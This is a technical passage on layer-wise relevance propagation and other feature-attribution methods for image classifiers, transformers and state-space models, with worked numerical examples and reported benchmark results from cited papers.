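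The opposing view is that a map should describe the network. Changing x₂ from 3 to 5 in the first image would reverse the network's answer, and a map that left x₂ blank would hide this from an engineer who wants to know what happens if the lighting sensor fails. Marking x₂ is correct by the definition of faithfulness used since the start. The mistake is to conclude that an input is related to the label because the network uses it, which no map of the network alone can justify.

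LRP's rules are inconsistent about whether a suppressor receives relevance. In the first image, the basic rule gives x₁ a relevance of 4 and x₂ a relevance of −3. The positive-only rule gives x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ nothing, which looks like the answer the statistical definition requires, but it leaves out the suppressor x₂ only because of its negative sign. If the second input measures darkness instead, x₂ = 10 − n, the classifier x₁ + x₂ − 10 has the same information and gives the same answers. For the first image, the inputs are then 4 and 7, and the positive-only rule gives x₂ about 0.64 of the score and x₁ about 0.36.

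Suppressors may also affect the benchmarks above. The lighting varies across the CLEVR-XAI images, so a network could use the grey surface to judge how bright the light is before it names a colour. The surface would then be a suppressor, and a faithful map would lose points for marking it. I know of no evidence that the network did this, but we could not detect it from the answer key.

### People as judges

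Early work on explanation methods often judged maps by whether they agreed with what people found important in a picture. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the resulting confirmation bias. People tend to accept a map that marks the object, and if a map marks something odd, they can't tell whether the fault lies with the network or with the map. According to the paper, human inspection is still useful for finding faults.

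It is better to give human judges a task with a right answer. Colin and colleagues based *What I cannot predict, I do not understand* on such tasks, and Hesse and colleagues list this framework among the studies with human subjects. As the title suggests, an explanation should help a person predict what the model will do. The researcher can check each prediction against the model's real output, so nobody has to decide whether a map looks convincing.

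Another such task is diagnosing a model's errors. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* reports that two studies from 2020, one of them *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that people struggled to do this with such explanations.

These results concern feature attribution in general, not LRP specifically. They also depend on both the map and its reader. People can do badly with a faithful map if they misread it, as they might with negative relevance on a suppressor. They can also do well with an unfaithful map that happens to draw attention to the object, since for most photographs it is a good guess that the network recognised the object. User studies are therefore the right test of whether maps are useful, but they can't replace tests in which the researcher controls what the network can use.

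## Relevance propagation in residual networks and transformers

LRP's first rules assume that every neuron computes a weighted sum with fixed weights. Newer image classifiers break this assumption. Residual networks send activations along two paths and add the results, and transformers multiply activations by one another and rescale them by factors that change from image to image.

### Skip connections and batch normalisation

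A residual block computes y = F(x) + x, where F is a short stack of convolutional layers and the added x is the skip connection. Addition is a weighted sum with weights of 1, so the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the two contributions. If the layers contribute 3 to a neuron and the skip connection contributes 1, they get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. But if the contributions have opposite signs and nearly cancel, the shares become very large. This can happen repeatedly in ResNet-50, which has 16 such blocks in a row.

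Batch normalisation is easier to handle because canonisation merges it into the neighbouring convolution. However, its shift then acts as a bias and absorbs some relevance.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) was an early proposal for these networks. A year later, Eric Nyiri and Olivier Gibaru proposed a more radical change in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their rule does not divide by the neuron's sum at all. For a fully connected layer with N inputs it is

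Rᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼRⱼ

A sum close to zero cannot make a share become very large, and the user has no parameter to tune. The disadvantage is that strongly active neurons influence the map more than their relevance warrants. In the two-input network, h₁ has four times the relevance of h₂ but passes on eight times as much, because its contributions add up to 2 and those of h₂ to 1. Scaled to the score of 5, the map is (6.11, −1.11), while the basic rule gives (5, 0). Nyiri and Gibaru describe relevance as conserved up to a factor, but this guarantees very little, since any map with a non-zero total can be rescaled to match the score.

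Without the division, the two paths through a residual block can return relevance on very different scales, and adding them produces visible artefacts. The method therefore rescales the relevance on each path so that its total is the same at the start of the block as at the end. The paper acknowledges that this step divides by a sum that may be small. A second problem arises in blocks that halve the resolution, where the skip connection uses a 1×1 filter with a stride of 2. The filter covers only one position in four, so relevance on that path returns to isolated points.

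To test the rule, Nyiri and Gibaru kept only the highest-ranked part of each image, blackened the rest and measured accuracy. On pictures of cats and dogs, a network based on VGG-16 reached 81% accuracy with the 15% of input values that their rule ranked highest, against 62% with the best older rule. On ResNet-50, the epsilon rule overflowed unless ε was above 1 and the gamma rule gave very bad maps, so they compared their rule only with the alpha-beta rule, which it beat. The gamma rule was the best method at pixel-flipping on ResNet-50 in *Playing the Network Backward*, so its failure here may be due to the setup rather than the rule.

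They also showed the VGG networks only the pixels that ResNet-50's maps ranked highest. Even with 99% of the pixels, the VGG networks were only 82% accurate, and the paper concludes that the two designs use different pixels. But the missing pixels, about 500 scattered black dots, may simply have disturbed the VGG networks. A control with 500 random dots would test this. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also agreed on the class of only 1,178 of the 2,000 complete images, while VGG-16 and VGG-19 agreed on 1,464.

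### Products of activations

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An image 224 pixels wide gives 14×14 = 196 tokens. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token collect information from all the others:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼvᵢ

The value vᵢ is computed from token i. The attention weight pᵢⱼ depends on how well a "key" computed from token i matches a "query" computed from token j. A softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network also uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation.

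In a convolutional layer, the weights are the same for every image, so all the relevance can be assigned to the activations. In attention, both the attention weight and the value depend on the image. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 8, their product is 4. Setting either one to zero removes the whole 4, and gradient times input also assigns 4 to each, so both methods give a total of 8. Splitting the 4 equally or assigning it all to the value would give the correct total, but the product alone doesn't determine which to choose.

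Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. If all of a token's numbers double, their standard deviation doubles too, and the output stays the same. The slope in that direction is therefore almost zero, and so is gradient times input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the fraction of relevance that survives is

1 − Var / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

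### Treating the attention weights as constants

An earlier adaptation of LRP, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), measured the relevance of attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer, and did not continue to the input. Ali and colleagues go all the way down by treating the attention weights and the standard deviations as fixed numbers for the image at hand. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and the basic rule applies:

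R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ] R(yⱼ)

The method treats layer normalisation as subtracting the mean and then multiplying by a constant, which cancels in the fraction of the propagation rule. A programmer only has to mark such quantities as constants and compute gradient times input, so the method takes no more computation than a gradient.

Under this simplification, queries and keys receive no relevance, so the map shows which information a token collected and from where, but not why it attended there. A patch that only steers attention towards another patch therefore stays blank on the map.

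The main test started from an empty input, added the most relevant parts first and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. These are the results for two collections of film reviews and one of handwritten digits:

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.324 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.358 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.942 |
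| Constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| Constant normalisation factors | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.948 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network. Nearly all the improvement over gradient times input comes from holding the normalisation factors constant. Holding only the attention weights constant helped slightly on SST-2 and hurt on IMDB. The only image data were digits cut into small regions and processed as a graph, so the study did not test photographs.

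The relevances also added up to roughly the network's scores, apart from what the biases absorbed. For gradient times input on the digits, the totals moved in almost the opposite direction to the scores. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of these rules covered only the attention blocks and skipped the activation functions in the layers between them.

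### Passing relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also give relevance to the queries and keys. Samek and Lapuschkin are among the authors. The method first divides the relevance of yⱼ among the products pᵢⱼvᵢ in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the weight and half to the value. If d runs over the numbers in a token, the weight receives

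R(pᵢⱼ) = Σ_d [pᵢⱼvᵢ_d / (2yⱼ_d + ε)] R(yⱼ_d)

An equal split of relevance between the two factors of a product is the Shapley value with zero as the baseline. The product is zero until both factors are present, so the factor added second gets credit for the whole product, and each factor is second in half of the orders.

The relevance of the weights must then pass through the softmax. With inputs xᵢ, outputs sᵢ and relevance Rᵢ′ on the outputs, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

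Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σₖ Rₖ′)

For inputs 2 and 0, the softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has relevance 4 and the second has none, the first input receives 2 × (4 − 0.88 × 4), or about 0.95, and the second receives nothing. The other 3.05 goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by pointing out that a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, as a bias would. When they tried to assign all the relevance to the inputs, values grew to around 10¹⁵ and the maps looked like random noise.

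The rule still has the zero-point problem. Adding 1 to both inputs leaves the softmax outputs unchanged but changes the inputs' relevances to 1.43 and −0.48, which still total 0.95. The division of relevance between the inputs therefore depends on a constant that has no effect on the network's output.

Achtibat and colleagues pass relevance unchanged through the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation, as Ali and colleagues do in effect. Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule in the linear layers of vision transformers, because the epsilon rule gives noisy maps there. They measure faithfulness by the area between the two removal curves, as the symmetric relevance gain does. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and LLaMa 2-7b is a language model from 2023.

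| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| Constant attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
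| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The new treatment of attention makes a clear difference on the language model, but on the image classifier it adds only 0.13, compared with 3.53 for switching from the epsilon to the gamma rule. For maps of a vision transformer, the choice of rule in the linear layers therefore matters far more than the treatment of the softmax. Using the gamma rule also brings back the concern that maps made with a large γ may hardly depend on the class, which removal tests can miss.

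The largest advantage appeared on Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that routes each token through selected "expert" layers. When the model answered questions about a text, AttnLRP put the highest relevance on a word of the correct answer in 96% of cases, against 50% when attention weights were treated as constants. This measures plausibility, and the paper notes that the model may also use other words.

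Researchers have not settled on one approach. Holding the attention weights constant remains common, while *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that process images and text together. New proposals for vision transformers include *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) and *HiLRP* (2026), which is described in its subtitle as respecting conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid writing rules for each architecture by running LRP on the graph of elementary operations that the software records during the forward pass. The method postpones a division until the information required for it is available.

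### The relevance of position

Attention treats its tokens as an unordered set, so a transformer has to add information about where each patch lies. In the simplest design, it adds a learned list of numbers Pᵢ for position i to the content Eᵢ of the patch. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP ignore this part of the input and therefore lose relevance. They divide the relevance of the sum zᵢ = Eᵢ + Pᵢ with the epsilon rule:

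R(Pᵢ) = [Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε)] R(zᵢ)

If a token's input is the sum of 3 from its content and 1 from its position, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 for the content and 2 for the position. A map of the content alone would omit the position's share. Not every earlier study omitted it, since Ali and colleagues summed relevance over the combined tokens. Many language models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and for these the method assigns relevance to the rotation in every layer.

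Bakish and colleagues prove that the rules conserve relevance, but in the final map they add up only the positive parts of both kinds of relevance. Without the negative parts, the sum no longer equals the score.

They compared their maps with AttnLRP's on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, accuracy stayed higher with their method in all six comparisons, by about 4 points on average for the predicted class. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, their method did worse than AttnLRP in three of the six. Their maps also matched object outlines slightly better, which is evidence only of plausibility.

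Maps of positional relevance alone covered whole animals, while AttnLRP's maps highlighted a few patches. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position captures structure and expect it to matter more for objects with typical surroundings, such as boats on water, but they did not test this. A red patch in such a map is also hard to interpret, because the position numbers are the same for every photograph. The patch can be red partly because of where it is, and editing its content would not remove that part of its relevance.

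### Mamba and other state-space models

State-space models process a sequence of tokens one at a time and keep a running summary, the state. In Mamba, a 2023 design, the factors that decide how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new token to add depend on the token itself, so the update again involves products of two activations. If the network keeps half of an old state of 4 and the new token adds 3, the new state is 5. When the factors are treated as constants, the old state gets two fifths of the relevance and the token gets three fifths. Otherwise, some of the relevance could also go to the factors.

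Bakish and colleagues cite MambaLRP, a 2024 paper by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and co-authors, as the extension of LRP to these models. Its results do not necessarily hold for image versions of Mamba, where the MambaLIFT paper reported better removal scores for its own method than for LRP.

### What a map can resolve inside a patch

A vision transformer's first layer is in effect a convolution with 16×16 filters and a stride of 16, so each pixel belongs to exactly one patch. Spreading each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels gives flat squares of 256 pixels, more than twice the area of a first-layer CaffeNet filter, with no overlap to soften their edges. Maps built from attention weights are limited to the same resolution because they contain one value per token.

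As with CaffeNet, LRP can trace relevance to single pixels, because each of the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers in a patch has its own weights. But every patch uses the same weights, so even an area of uniform colour can show a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. Relevance can also jump at the border between two patches, because the pixels on either side feed different tokens. Averaging over every possible shift would take 16 maps for CaffeNet and 256 for such a transformer.

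Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, use random shifts instead. The method works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image, each slightly rotated or shifted and with a little noise.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient with the attention weights and normalisation factors held constant.
3. Undo the rotation or shift of each result and average them.
4. Multiply the average by the pixel values.

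The second step resembles the approach of Ali and colleagues. For a product p(x)·x, the slope is p(x) + p′(x)·x, and the method keeps only the first term. Wróbel and colleagues regard the second term as the main source of instability, because it measures how quickly the attention weights change.

In one example, Wróbel and colleagues rotated a photograph by 5 degrees and moved it 20 pixels sideways and 8 pixels vertically. AttnLRP's map changed noticeably, while theirs stayed much the same. The sideways move shifts the content by 4 pixels relative to the patches, so the transformer receives different tokens. A method that averages over such shifts is bound to be steadier, but that does not make it more faithful to how the network treats the original image. Wróbel and colleagues write that the patterns they remove contribute to the model's behaviour. Their map is better for finding out which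 feature of the animal matters, but worse for finding out whether the network is sensitive to the position of the patch borders.

Some transformers merge patches as they go and, like GoogLeNet, end with a 7×7 grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) shows that Grad-CAM maps of three such networks consist of visible squares 32 pixels wide. One of the three, Swin, computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. The other two have no shifted windows and show the squares at least as strongly, so the squares must come from enlarging the 7×7 grid. Gradient maps of Swin had no such squares, but they did have a finer texture aligned with the windows. The paper reports this observation without a measurement.

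In a map drawn at the tokens of a late layer, a token's position also may not match the part of the image it represents. The receptive field grows gradually in a convolutional network, but attention can bring in information from the opposite corner of the image in the first layer, so the token at a dog's ear may represent its tail. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses AttnLRP to trace each token back to the parts of the image that produced it.

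### Relevance of single neurons and channels

Every backward pass of LRP also computes the relevance of the neurons inside the network, which the heatmap does not show. Concept relevance propagation, introduced by Achtibat and co-authors in 2023, uses these values. The user ranks the neurons or channels of a layer by relevance, then looks at example inputs to find out what the top ones respond to.

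One can also continue the backward pass from a single neuron and set the relevance of the others to zero. In the two-input network, the basic rule then gives (6, −2) for h₁ and (−1, 2) for h₂. The usual map is their sum, (5, 0), which leaves x₂ blank even though x₂ lowers one neuron and raises the other. Separate maps could also help with the sheep by showing whether the relevance along its outline comes from a channel that detects short curved edges or from one that detects the shape of a head. Someone still has to decide what each channel detects, usually from a handful of pictures, and may be wrong.

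Achtibat and colleagues tried out such a ranking by changing neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. For a sentence about where ice bears live, the model's next word was "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that was active in texts about cold. They switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, which they had linked to sweets. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the second neuron can push the model towards sweets. It is weaker evidence that the first neuron was responsible for "Arctic", because the edit changed both at once.

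### Predicting the effect of replaced activations

A more systematic test, activation patching, uses two inputs. The researcher runs the network on both, replaces one activation in the first run with its value from the second, and records how much the output changes. This measures the effect directly, but it needs a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

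predicted change = (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Here, a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaces the slope with an LRP coefficient, the relevance an activation receives per unit of its value. Both estimates need two forward passes and one backward pass.

The clearest result comes from the language model GPT-2 Large, on sentences it must complete with the name of the person who receives something. After "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed the bill to", the next word should be "Anna". For the outputs of the fully connected blocks, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.006 with the gradient and 0.956 with LRP. LRP's predictions therefore accounted for about 91% of the variation, and the gradient's for almost none. Rezaei Jafari also found that LRP identified the parts of a network that perform a task about as faithfully as integrated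 gradients, with less computation.

Replacing activations with values from another run tests faithfulness more directly than removing pixels. Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the relevances, whereas here each relevance gives a prediction with a sign and a size, which the researcher can compare with a measurement. The network also computed the replacement values from an ordinary input, while a grey square or a block of random colours may be unlike anything in its training data. Combining activations from two runs can still produce an unusual state, but it usually disturbs the network less.

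The result of this test depends on the propagation rule, as it does in every other test. If the replacement value is zero, the predicted change is the relevance with its sign reversed. In the two-input network, the positive-only rule then predicts that removing x₂ lowers the score by 1, but the score actually rises by 1. A correlation is also unaffected by overall scale, so predictions that are all double the actual changes would still score perfectly.

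The figure of 0.956 is for one kind of component in one language model on one task. It does not cover the last steps of computing an image map, from the first layer to the pixels, where strides and patches leave patterns. A researcher could run the same experiment in an image classifier by replacing GoogLeNet's activations over an animal's face with those from a photograph of another species in the same pose, doing the same for the body, and comparing the changes in the score with the relevance of those activations.
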